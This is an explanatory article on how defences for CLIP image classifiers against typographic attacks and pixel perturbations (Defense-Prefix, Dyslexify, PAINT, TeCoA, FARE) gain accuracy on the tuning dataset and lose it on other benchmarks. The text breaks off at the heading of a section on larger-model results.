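# Defences Tuned on One Image Dataset: Gains There and Losses on Other Benchmarks

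## What does it mean for a defence to gain on one dataset and lose on another?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a list, such as "dog" or "teapot". People can deliberately make it choose the wrong label by altering the picture in ways that would not mislead a human viewer. A defence is a change to the classifier or its input that keeps more of its answers right when this happens. Researchers usually develop a defence on one collection of labelled pictures, very often ImageNet or part of it, and the benefit may not extend to pictures from other collections. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tested a defence against misleading text in pictures. It raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from ImageNet-100, the dataset used to tune it, by 1.94 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on aircraft photographs by 3.42 points. Schlarmann, Singh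 and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found larger losses in a model trained on ImageNet to resist pixel-level attacks.

The claim that a defence "loses on other datasets" is easy to misread because it can describe several different findings. Even whether the defence gains or loses can depend on which model a paper starts from.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Unlike a conventional classifier, which can return only the labels it was trained on, CLIP has no fixed set of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (long lists of numbers) in the same space. Training uses batches of 32,768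 pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text, and away from those of the other texts in the batch.

This makes it possible to classify pictures without further training. The user writes a short text for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a mouse" and so on, and CLIP returns the class whose text vector lies closest in direction to the image vector. If φ(x) is the vector of image x, and ψ(tₖ) the vector of the text for class k, the rule is:

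predicted class = the k with the largest cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. To get probabilities, CLIP divides each cosine by a small temperature, τ, takes the exponential, and scales the results to add up to 1. If a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.27 with the dog text and 0.24 with the mouse text, "dog" gets about 95% of the probability when τ is 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues allowed. An attacker can change the answer to "mouse" by moving the image vector enough to overcome the 0.03 difference.

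Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, a term they use for any test on a dataset that the model did not train on. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. Better wording for the class texts, averaged over many variants, added almost 5 points on ImageNet, so two papers that test the same CLIP model can report somewhat different accuracies. The image encoder stays the same for every dataset and only the list of class texts changes, so a defence that modifies the encoder to improve results on ImageNet can also affect results on food or satellite pictures.

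### Attacks and defences

The simplest attack on CLIP, the typographic attack, needs no computation. A misleading word in the image pulls the image vector towards the text for the wrong class. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) show a dog wearing a yellow tag with the word "mouse" on it, which CLIP labels a mouse.

To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker searches for an altered image that the model mislabels, keeping every pixel value within a limit ε of the original. Researchers write ε as a fraction of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values, so 2/255 allows a change of two steps. Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations of that size as completely imperceptible, and say that a viewer who pays close attention could notice 4/255. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, calculates how each pixel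 value affects the model's error. It moves all the values a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. Corruptions such as noise, blur or fog also degrade an image, but they aren't designed to fool a particular model.

Defences intervene at different points. Adversarial fine-tuning continues training an existing model on perturbed images, which changes the image encoder. Azuma and Matsui leave both encoders unchanged and learn a single extra word vector, which they insert before the class name in the prompt. Hufe and colleagues do no training, but switch off the parts of the image encoder that pass on written text, one after another, and stop before accuracy on ImageNet-100 falls by a full point. "Tuned on" therefore includes using a dataset only to decide when to stop, as well as training on it.

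The defender has a harder task than the attacker. In the formal problem statement in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the test dataset and the correct label of every image in it. The defender has to finalise the model beforehand, without knowing which dataset will be used, and aims for the lowest average error over all the possible datasets under the worst permitted perturbation. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, describes the difficulty as learning protection that generalises instead of memorising one dataset's attack patterns.

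### Measuring a gain or a loss

For a dataset d, let A_d be the share of images that a model classifies correctly. The change that a defence brings about is then

Δ_d = A_d(defended model) − A_d(base model)

where the base model is the model before the defence. The unit is the percentage point. A fall from 36% to 33% is 3 points, although it wipes out about 8% of the correct answers.

Researchers can calculate Δ_d for clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and for attacked accuracy, measured on images that an attacker has altered. They can calculate each on the matched set, which comes from the same source as the tuning data, and on other datasets, which played no part in the tuning. A paper that leaves out any of these four quantities can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

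Zhang and colleagues tuned their defence on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, with perturbations of up to 1/255, on that dataset and 15 others. Compared with the model in their table's "CLIP" row, clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, to 73.5%, but rose by an average of 2.6 points on the other datasets, to 55.3%. Accuracy under attack rose by 39.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet and by 28.7 on the others. On these figures, the defence protects fairly well on other datasets without lowering average clean accuracy there.

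Whether a defence gains or loses on a dataset can depend on which base model it is compared with. The "CLIP" row shows CLIP after fine-tuning on clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures, not the model OpenAI released, and the fine-tuning seems to have already done a good deal of damage. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, this fine-tuned CLIP scores 31.2% and the defended model 35.2%, a gain of 4 points. But Azuma and Matsui measured 58.7% on the same dataset for original CLIP with the same type of image encoder, which is more than 23 points above the defended model. The two papers may have used different prompts and prepared the images differently, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Someone who already runs original CLIP needs the comparison with that model to judge how much accuracy they would lose by adopting the defence.

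Averages can hide as much as the choice of base. In Zhang and colleagues' results, clean accuracy rises by 2.6 points on average, but it rises by 11.6 points on food pictures and falls by 3.1 on cats and dogs. Accuracy under attack means little unless the strength of the attack is also given. When the attack limit rises from 1/255 to 4/255, the same defence's average accuracy under attack on the other datasets drops from 35.4% to 8.7%.

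### Three different kinds of loss

The table below uses invented figures. Each row under the base model is a separate defence, with its change in points in brackets.

| | Matched set, clean | Matched set, attacked | Another dataset, clean | Another dataset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Clean accuracy falls elsewhere | 71% (+1) | 45% (+25) | 52% (−8) | 45% (+25) |
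| Protection carries over, but weakly | 70% (0) | 45% (+25) | 60% (0) | 28% (+8) |
| Attacked accuracy itself falls elsewhere | 70% (0) | 45% (+25) | 60% (0) | 15% (−5) |

These defences look almost identical when tested only on the matched dataset, but they perform very differently on the other one, which matters to anyone who wants to use them there.

A fall in clean accuracy affects every user, whether or not anyone attacks the classifier, so whether the defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of the images carries an attack, overall accuracy on the other dataset changes by −8(1 − q) + 25q points, which is positive only when q exceeds 8/33, or about 24%. Few ordinary uses of a classifier would face attacks on a quarter of their images, though a filter that people are trying to get past might.

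Weak protection is disappointing but does no harm. The defence with +8 points leaves the user better off than before on every attacked image set and no worse off on clean ones. The danger is that the user relies on the +25 points from the matched set. Judging whether protection is really weaker also takes some care, because clean accuracy in practice caps attacked accuracy, and datasets differ in difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the defence gained 39.7 points under attack on the matched set and 28.7 on the others. The gap is smaller relative to clean accuracy, of which the defended model keeps 73% under attack on the matched set and 64% on the others, so part of the shortfall reflects harder datasets.

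If a defence lowers accuracy on attacked images, it has made the model easier to fool on that dataset and isn't worth using there, however often attacks occur. This can only happen if the base model still gets some attacked images right. Under the perturbations that Schlarmann and colleagues used, original CLIP scored 0.0% or 0.1% on each of 14 datasets, so a defence could hardly lower its accuracy. Typographic attacks are milder. In Azuma and Matsui's tests, misleading words cut CLIP's average accuracy over ten datasets from 61.6% to 34.6%, so a defence could still lower it considerably.

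Real defences can combine these outcomes, most obviously a fall in clean accuracy together with weaker protection.

### What counts as "other"

A test can differ from the tuning data in several ways, the mildest being new pictures of the same classes. Radford and colleagues tested this without any defence by fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, and it also rose on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed ImageNet's method of collecting pictures. But it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, which show familiar objects as artwork and drawings. So tuning can lower a model's accuracy on new pictures of the classes it was tuned on, even without a defence.

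New classes are a bigger change, because the model has to separate categories that it didn't have to separate during tuning. A new kind of attack can also differ from the tuning conditions, even when the images stay the same. A defence tuned on words pasted into images by a program may be tested on handwritten notes, and one trained on noise may be tested on fog. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with a two-step search for perturbations. On the other datasets, it averaged 35.4% against a 100-step version of that search and 30.1% against AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks with the same pixel limit.

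Many tests change more than one of these things at once, and a loss then gives no indication of which change was responsible. The datasets that recur most often in this literature differ a good deal in how far they lie from ImageNet:

- ImageNet has 1,000 classes of objects and animals, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 images for testing. It was the basis of the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe.
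- The ImageNet variants mostly keep ImageNet's classes and change the pictures. Besides ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch they include ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier models got wrong), ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions, with only some classes in common) and ImageNet-C (ImageNet's own test images with added corruptions).
- ImageNet-100 is a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. Azuma and Matsui describe theirs as a random selection, while *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label, uses a fixed list from earlier work, with 5,000 test images. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the lists agree.
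- Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes, 25,250 of them for testing.
- FGVC-Aircraft has 10,000 photographs of 100 aircraft variants, which Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, collected from plane spotters. Some variants differ mainly in length, so that counting windows may be the best way to tell them apart. A third of the images are for testing, and one point of accuracy is about 33 images.
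- Stanford Cars has 16,185 images in 196 classes, typically defined by make, model and year, such as "2012 Tesla Model S" in the description that *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) gives.
- EuroSAT is the furthest from ImageNet. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, assembled 27,000 satellite images in 10 classes of land use and land cover. CLIP is weak on such pictures to begin with, and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that its defence, which did well nearly everywhere else, fell short on EuroSAT and on a dataset of tissue samples. The paper puts this down to their distance from the natural images in CLIP's own training data.

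## What happened when defences against misleading text were tuned on ImageNet-100?

Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix is a learned word vector, and Hufe and colleagues' Dyslexify switches off parts of the image encoder. Neither method retrains CLIP, so the effect on ordinary pictures from other datasets should be small, and in most published tests it is about a point or less. But both methods use ImageNet-100 to decide what to change, and in a direct comparison on one model, both lost more than a point on aircraft photographs.

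### How Defense-Prefix learns one vector

CLIP's text encoder starts by looking up a stored vector for each word of a prompt. Azuma and Matsui add one entry, DP, for use in prompts such as "a photo of a DP dog". The prefix is meant to make the class name match the animal and not the written word. A picture of a dog with a "mouse" tag lies close to "a photo of a mouse", but it should lie much further from "a photo of a DP mouse".

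Training repeats four steps:

1. A program takes a picture from ImageNet-100 and makes a copy with the name of a wrong class written on it, in one of three fonts and eight colours, at a random position.
2. CLIP classifies the copy, using the 100 class names with the prefix in front. The defence loss is −log p_DP(correct class), which shrinks as the correct class gets more of the probability.
3. CLIP classifies the clean original twice, without the prefix (probabilities p) and with it (p_DP). The identity loss is Σₖ p(k) log [p(k) / p_DP(k)], which is zero when the prefix changes nothing.
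4. An optimiser adjusts the DP vector to reduce the defence loss plus three times the identity loss.

Azuma and Matsui made ten passes over the data, varying the rest of the prompt across 81 templates. The defence doesn't change the image encoder, so someone with a large archive of image vectors can adopt it without recomputing them.

The defence loss uses the correct ImageNet-100 labels and falls with any change that makes those labels more likely, whether or not the change has to do with text. The identity loss doesn't use the labels and only penalises departures from the original predictions on clean ImageNet-100 pictures. Neither loss includes class names from outside the hundred, such as aircraft variants or textures.

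### How Dyslexify chooses what to switch off

The image encoders in these experiments are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them through a series of layers. An extra vector, the class token, is processed alongside the patches and becomes the image vector at the end. In every layer, several attention heads copy information from the patches to the class token, and each head selects patches in its own way.

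Hufe and colleagues first fitted simple classifiers to the class token after each layer. Classifiers for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. Classifiers for the written word did poorly until about halfway through the model, then improved abruptly and passed 99% accuracy at the last layer. This suggested that a few attention heads in the later layers add information about the text to the class token.

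To find them, the researchers took 10,000 photographs with little text of their own, wrote words at the bottom centre, and measured how much of each head's attention landed there. The score of head h, summed over the images x, is

T_h = Σₓ (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

The search then goes through the heads from the highest score downwards. It switches each head off by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 training pictures with and without wrong words written on them. A head stays on if switching it off doesn't improve accuracy on the pictures with wrong words. The search ends when switching off the next head that helps would bring the total loss of accuracy on pictures without the words to a full point, or after ten heads in a row that didn't help. It switched off 29 of 288 heads (10.1%) on ViT-L, the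 second smallest of the five encoders tested, and between 4.5% and 6.2% on the other four.

### The comparison on one model

Hufe and colleagues ran both defences on the ViT-L model of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and trained the DP vector themselves on ImageNet-100. The last three rows of the table show results for photographs of objects with a wrong word on a note or tag.

| Test set | Base model | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
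|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, clean (matched) | 79.76 | 81.70 (+1.94) | 79.52 (−0.24) |
| Food-101, clean | 90.48 | 89.83 (−0.65) | 89.31 (−1.17) |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.36 | 32.94 (−3.42) | 34.62 (−1.74) |
| RTA-100, attacked | 54.40 | 62.20 (+7.80) | 71.00 (+16.60) |
| Disentangling, attacked | 50.56 | 82.78 (+32.22) | 60.56 (+10.00) |
| PAINT photographs, attacked | 61.81 | 71.82 (+10.01) | 76.36 (+14.55) |

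On ImageNet-100, Defense-Prefix protects the model and also raises clean accuracy. On Aircraft, however, it classifies about 114 fewer of the 3,333 test images correctly than the base model does, a loss of more than 9% of the base model's correct answers. Dyslexify loses about half as much accuracy on Aircraft, but nearly twice as much as Defense-Prefix on Food-101. The comparison covers only these two other datasets, and which defence does less damage depends on which of them matters more to the user.

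The results on the attacked photographs are also inconclusive. Dyslexify is ahead by 8.8 points on RTA-100 and by 4.5 on the PAINT photographs, while Defense-Prefix is ahead by 22 on the Disentangling set. RTA-100 is the most informative of the three because it has 1,000 pictures. The other two have 180 and 110, so a few photographs can change a score by several points.

Dyslexify's one-point limit on losses applied only to ImageNet-100, where losses stayed well below it. ViT-L lost more than a point on both Food-101 and Aircraft. Hufe and colleagues describe these losses as close to the limit, and the four other model sizes changed by no more than a point on either dataset. The search switched off a larger share of heads in ViT-L than in any other model, which may be why it lost the most.

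The limit also failed to catch a much larger loss, in reading. On a test where the model sees a picture of text and picks the matching word from a short list, Dyslexify cut ViT-L's accuracy from 65.8% to 35.5%. Hufe and colleagues expected this and recommend the altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the benefit of being able to read. A check on ImageNet-100 was unlikely to reveal this loss, because recognising objects such as teapots rarely requires reading.

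### Did the prefix learn ImageNet-100 itself?

Hufe and colleagues suggest that the DP vector, while learning to resist text, also picked up features that help to classify ImageNet-100, and that this limited how well it generalised. This would explain the gain on ImageNet-100 and the losses elsewhere. The hypothesis is plausible because the defence loss rewards correct ImageNet-100 answers however the vector produces them, but Hufe and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to train the vector on attacked food pictures and see whether the gain moves to Food-101.

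The size of the gain on clean images is also uncertain. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, reran Defense-Prefix from its official code on five OpenCLIP models. On ViT-L, clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 went from 79.9% to 79.8%. Across all five models, the change ranged from −0.6 to +0.7 points. Accuracy under attack on RTA-100 and the PAINT photographs was within a point of what Hufe and colleagues had found, so the defence worked in the rerun, but without the earlier gain on clean images.

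The training settings may account for the difference. Hufe and colleagues used batches of 64 pictures for six passes, while Azuma and Matsui used batches of 512 for ten. The smaller batches mean the vector is adjusted nearly five times as often, which would give it more opportunity to fit ImageNet-100. If so, the +1.94 is a result of one training recipe rather than the method itself. We can't tell from the rerun whether the Aircraft loss would disappear as well, because Liu and colleagues measured clean classification accuracy only on ImageNet-100.

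### The original results on ten datasets

Azuma and Matsui had tested their method much more widely, though on a smaller model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They compared it with two earlier defences. The first, from Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau's *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022), applies a learned linear layer to CLIP's output vectors to try to separate written words from visual concepts. The version in this comparison was trained on the full ImageNet and 182,329 English words. The second, PAINT, from Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues' *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), fine-tunes the image encoder and then averages its weights with the original ones. For PAINT, Azuma and Matsui fine-tuned the encoder on the same kind of attacked ImageNet-100 pictures they had used for their own method.

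The table gives the base model's clean accuracy and the change, in points, under each defence. The "no identity loss" column shows results for Defense-Prefix trained with the defence loss alone.

| Dataset | Base model | Defense-Prefix | No identity loss | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.02 | +0.46 | −6.21 | −0.20 | −7.64 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.64 | +0.64 | −3.63 | −0.16 | −8.11 |
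| Oxford Pets | 87.35 | −0.13 | −0.68 | −2.12 | −12.34 |
| Stanford Cars | 58.72 | −1.25 | −5.95 | −3.42 | −18.39 |
| Flowers-102 | 66.32 | −2.50 | −7.53 | −1.59 | −14.46 |
| Food-101 | 84.14 | −0.49 | −6.25 | −3.63 | −29.13 |
| Aircraft | 18.99 | +0.27 | −3.51 | −1.26 | −5.76 |
| DTD (textures) | 44.57 | −3.93 | −13.77 | −1.96 | −8.29 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.74 | −0.33 | −9.54 | −0.05 | −10.68 |
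| EuroSAT | 42.98 | +0.87 | −4.12 | −4.78 | −5.66 |
| Average | 61.55 | −0.64 | −6.12 | −1.92 | −12.05 |

Aircraft, the dataset with the largest loss in the later comparison, rose slightly here, by about nine images. The losses were on flowers and textures. So Defense-Prefix has no fixed weakness for aircraft, and nobody could have predicted from one experiment which dataset would lose most in the other. Wording may explain the loss on textures, though Azuma and Matsui did not examine this. DTD's class names are mostly adjectives such as "striped", and its prompt is the class name followed by "texture", whereas the vector was trained in front of names of objects and animals.

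Their other experiments suggest that the average drop of 0.64 points is not very stable. They varied the weight of the identity loss between 2 and 4, and average clean accuracy moved between 60.91% and 61.75% without any clear trend. The setting they adopted, 3, gave the lowest average, while at 2.5 the defended model was slightly better than CLIP on average. A statistical test would be needed to tell whether differences of this size exceed chance.

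Without the identity loss, average clean accuracy was 55.43% instead of 60.91%, and accuracy on all ten datasets fell below the base model's. Training computes this loss only on ImageNet-100 pictures, but it also preserved accuracy on satellite images and textures. A constraint on one dataset can evidently carry over to others, at least when the defence has only a single vector to adjust.

Training the vector on the defence loss alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet as a whole by 6.21 points. If the defence loss trained the vector to classify ImageNet-100, as Hufe and colleagues proposed, one might instead expect this training to help most on ImageNet. The result doesn't refute their hypothesis, because 900 of ImageNet's classes were not in the training data, and Azuma and Matsui did not report accuracy on the other hundred separately.

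Protection against attack carried over to other datasets more reliably than clean accuracy did. When the test pictures had wrong class names written on them, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy on all ten datasets, from 34.59% to 44.20% on average. The gains ranged from 3.7 points on Aircraft to 15.6 on Caltech-101. Azuma and Matsui also added a DP vector to the prompts of RegionCLIP, a model that finds and names objects in a picture, without training the vector for that task. When RegionCLIP was given the correct outlines of the objects, its score on attacked pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, rose from 25.0 to 41.0, while its score on clean ones barely changed (65.5 to 65.6).

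### A defence that lowered attacked accuracy

The linear layer of Materzyńska and colleagues did far more damage, lowering clean accuracy from 61.55% to 49.50% on average and from 84.14% to 55.01% on food. Accuracy fell on every dataset, by 7.6 points on ImageNet, which the layer had learned from, and by an average of 12.5 points on the other nine. Testing on ImageNet alone would therefore have considerably understated the loss.

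On three datasets the layer even lowered accuracy under attack:

| Dataset | Base model, attacked | Defended model, attacked | Attacked as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 21.02 | 15.79 | 36% before, 39% after |
| Food-101 | 56.27 | 43.41 | 67% before, 79% after |
| Aircraft | 10.83 | 8.28 | 57% before, 63% after |

The average over all ten attacked datasets rose all the same, from 34.59% to 37.44%.

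The last column shows that, relative to its clean accuracy, the defended model did slightly better under attack than the base model, so the layer does seem to have weakened the influence of written words. But it also seems to have removed so much of the information needed to tell one dish or car from another that the defended model gave fewer correct answers in total.

### Text from a program and text in photographs

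Most training data for these defences contain text that a program has pasted onto the picture, since photographing thousands of labelled objects takes a lot of work. An attacker in the street would use paper and a pen. For RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui wrote wrong names on coloured tags in several styles of lettering, attached them to objects and photographed them from distances between 10 centimetres and 2 metres. The same three defences rank quite differently on the two kinds of text:

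| | Pasted text, ten datasets | Disentangling photographs | PAINT photographs | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 34.59 | 43.27 | 50.00 | 47.20 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 37.44 | 77.78 | 55.45 | 57.60 |
| PAINT | 49.93 | 53.22 | 58.18 | 53.60 |
| Defense-Prefix | 44.20 | 71.93 | 63.64 | 58.00 |

PAINT gains 15.3 points on pasted text and an average of 8.2 on the three sets of photographs, while Defense-Prefix gains 9.6 and 17.7 respectively. The pasted words in the test were generated in the same way as those in training, with the same fonts, sizes and colours, so a defence that has learned what such text looks like has an advantage. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their method, Defense-Prefix, copes better with changes in the appearance of text. This makes sense because PAINT adjusts the encoder that processes the letters and can adapt to their style, whereas the Defense-Prefix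 vector acts only on the prompt.

PAINT may do better on photographs with larger models, however. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-L model on images with pasted text, and its accuracy on real photographs rose by 41 points, although the classes in those photographs were new to it. They also found that PAINT worked better on larger models. Azuma and Matsui tested it on only one small model, with one setting of the weight average.

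In a side experiment in the Dyslexify paper, Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet-100 pictures with pasted words from the untouched originals. It did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. (The AUC is the chance that a random picture with pasted text gets a higher score than a random original.) Many of the originals contain real text, such as watermarks, but the classifier still put them among the pictures without text because it had learned to recognise the pasting rather than text in general.

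The labels in this experiment counted an original image with a watermark as a picture without text, so a detector that correctly flagged the watermark would have been marked wrong. This is roughly what happened when Hufe and colleagues used the attention of a single head in ViT-B as the detector. Its AUC was only 0.887, but they found watermarks and copyright tags in the originals on which it was most active.

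Tuning on pasted text can still help against more natural-looking text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add wrong words to ImageNet-100 pictures in more natural forms, including neon signs, billboards and engraved plates. Base ViT-L scored 58.2% on these pictures, compared with 71.6% for Defense-Prefix and 74.4% for Dyslexify, both of which had been tuned on plain pasted words. This test changes the style of the text but keeps the ImageNet-100 classes.

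### Skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. They kept the one-point limit but replaced ImageNet-100 with ISIC2019, a collection of skin images that the model had to classify as benign or malignant. On one melanoma test set, a misleading word cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

On clean pictures, the result is the opposite of that on ViT-L. Accuracy fell by 0.33 points on ISIC2019, the matched set, but rose by 0.30 on the melanoma set, 0.50 on BCN20k and 4.54 on HAM10k. Choosing heads on one dataset therefore doesn't always lower accuracy on the others.

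This evidence is limited. All four datasets contain close-up pictures of skin, and ISIC2019 includes images from the BCN20k and HAM10k collections, so those two aren't really new sources, even though the model had to choose among seven or eight diagnoses on them instead of two. The base model was also weak on both, scoring 32.0% and 35.7%. Still, the experiment supports the idea that a hospital can tune the defence on pictures like its own instead of relying on ImageNet-100.

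### Defences from 2026

The two papers by Liu and colleagues also propose defences. Like Dyslexify, these defences find and suppress attention heads that respond to text, but they need few or no labels. The method in *Towards Robustness* probes each head with random directions in its output space and checks whether patches with text drive the response. The search uses 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute. Averaged over five model sizes, the method reached 71.7% on RTA-100, against 67.0% for Dyslexify and 63.6% for Defense-Prefix. It lost 0.54 points on clean ImageNet-100 pictures, slightly more than either of the others.

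In *Label-Free Localization*, one version of the defence lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points on ViT-bigG, the largest model. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by switching a head off only when its output for a picture is unusually strong compared with its output on clean pictures. With this change, the defence barely affects most pictures without text. It also protects somewhat less well, as average accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

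Such a switch ought to reduce the losses on other datasets too, but there is no evidence for that. The paper uses clean ImageNet-100 pictures to define what counts as unusual, edited ones to set the threshold, and held-out ones to measure the loss of clean classification accuracy. Outside ImageNet-100, both papers measure clean performance only on models that answer questions about pictures, where the effects were small. Aircraft pictures would make a good further test, since airliners often carry large lettering that might trigger the switch.

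Other methods remove the text, so they need no dataset for choosing heads or training a vector. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found text in about 40% of their 1.1 billion training images, left those images out, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy rose from 68.66% to 70.77% on clean ImageNet pictures, and from 35.73% to 68.78% on ImageNet pictures with misleading words. Training on a random sample of the same reduced size gave only 68.18% on clean pictures, so the improvement came from leaving out text, not from using fewer images. Few users could afford to retrain CLIP, and Cao, Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may lose the ability to read.

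Hufe and colleagues also compared Dyslexify, their own method, with detecting words in pictures and blurring them while the model is in use. On ImageNet-100 pictures with pasted words, blurring beat Dyslexify at every model size, by 2.9 points on ViT-L and 10.8 on ViT-G, and it changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. But the text detector has to run on every picture, and they reported no results for blurring on the photographed attacks.

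Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, take a similar approach with models that answer questions about images. Their method finds the text most likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and compares the answers the model gives for the edited images. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals. They report a recovery rate (roughly, the share of answers the editing corrects) of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate (roughly, the share it spoils) of 0.5–1.1%.

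## What does adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet do to other datasets?

Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify leave nearly all of CLIP unchanged and usually lower clean accuracy on other datasets by about a point. Adversarial fine-tuning adjusts the whole image encoder, and losses of more than ten points are common. In one case it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 4.6 points but lowered it on ImageNet-A by 38.3. The fine-tuned model does resist many perturbations that would otherwise make it misclassify images. This robustness improves on every dataset in the experiments below, though on some only slightly.

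### The training objective

Adversarial fine-tuning looks for encoder weights θ that keep a loss L low even when an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δᵢ for each training picture xᵢ:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ], where no pixel value changes by more than ε

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search within the budget ε, and the minimum outside them is the training. For each batch of pictures, the program first holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to find perturbations that raise the loss. It then holds the perturbations fixed and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The changed encoder has new weak points, so the search starts again with the next batch. The text encoder stays fixed throughout.

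The search only approximates the maximum, so with few steps the encoder trains against a weaker attacker than the formula describes. Each additional step requires another forward and backward pass through the encoder, and a ten-step search makes training take about eleven times as much computation as usual. Most researchers therefore fine-tune a finished CLIP on a dataset like ImageNet instead of repeating its original training under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that two passes over ImageNet with ten-step searches take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

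TeCoA and FARE, the two methods that researchers most often use as points of comparison, both follow this scheme but have different losses.

### TeCoA keeps the label

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. For a perturbed picture z with the correct label y, the loss is

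L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ]

where the sum runs over the texts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes (the formula leaves out the temperature). This is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, applied to CLIP's zero-shot answers. If the picture shows a dog, the perturbation moves the image vector away from "a photo of a dog" and towards the other texts, and the weight update pulls it back.

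Standard adversarial training uses no text and teaches the network a numbered output for each label. According to *Navigating the Trade-off*, this breaks the link between CLIP's two encoders and destroys its ability to classify without further training. TeCoA preserves the link by comparing images with texts. Mao and colleagues reported that it improved accuracy under attack by more than 31 points, averaged across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. But its loss includes only the texts for ImageNet's classes, so it doesn't penalise an update that spoils the match between a photograph of an airliner and the text "a photo of a 737-800".

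### FARE keeps the image vector

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor texts. A frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, computes the vector of the clean picture x. The loss is the squared distance between that vector and the one that the new encoder gives to the perturbed picture:

L_FARE = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

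The clean picture is one of the permitted versions z, so a small loss also means that clean pictures keep roughly their old vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this on 500 ImageNet pictures. With a training budget of 2/255, the average squared distance between new and original clean vectors was 33 for FARE and 237 for TeCoA. For comparison, an attack with a budget of 4/255 moves undefended CLIP's vectors by 904 on the same measure.

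They also proved that if fine-tuning moves an image vector by a fraction r of its length, its cosine with any text changes by at most 2r, including texts for classes outside ImageNet. The guarantee is rather loose. In the earlier example, the cosines for "dog" and "mouse" are 0.27 and 0.24, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if neither changes by more than 0.015, which means the vector may move by at most 0.75% of its length. Training keeps this distance small on ImageNet pictures, but the proof doesn't show that it stays small on satellite images, so testing is the only way to find out how much of CLIP's ability remains on other datasets.

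### Results on the larger model

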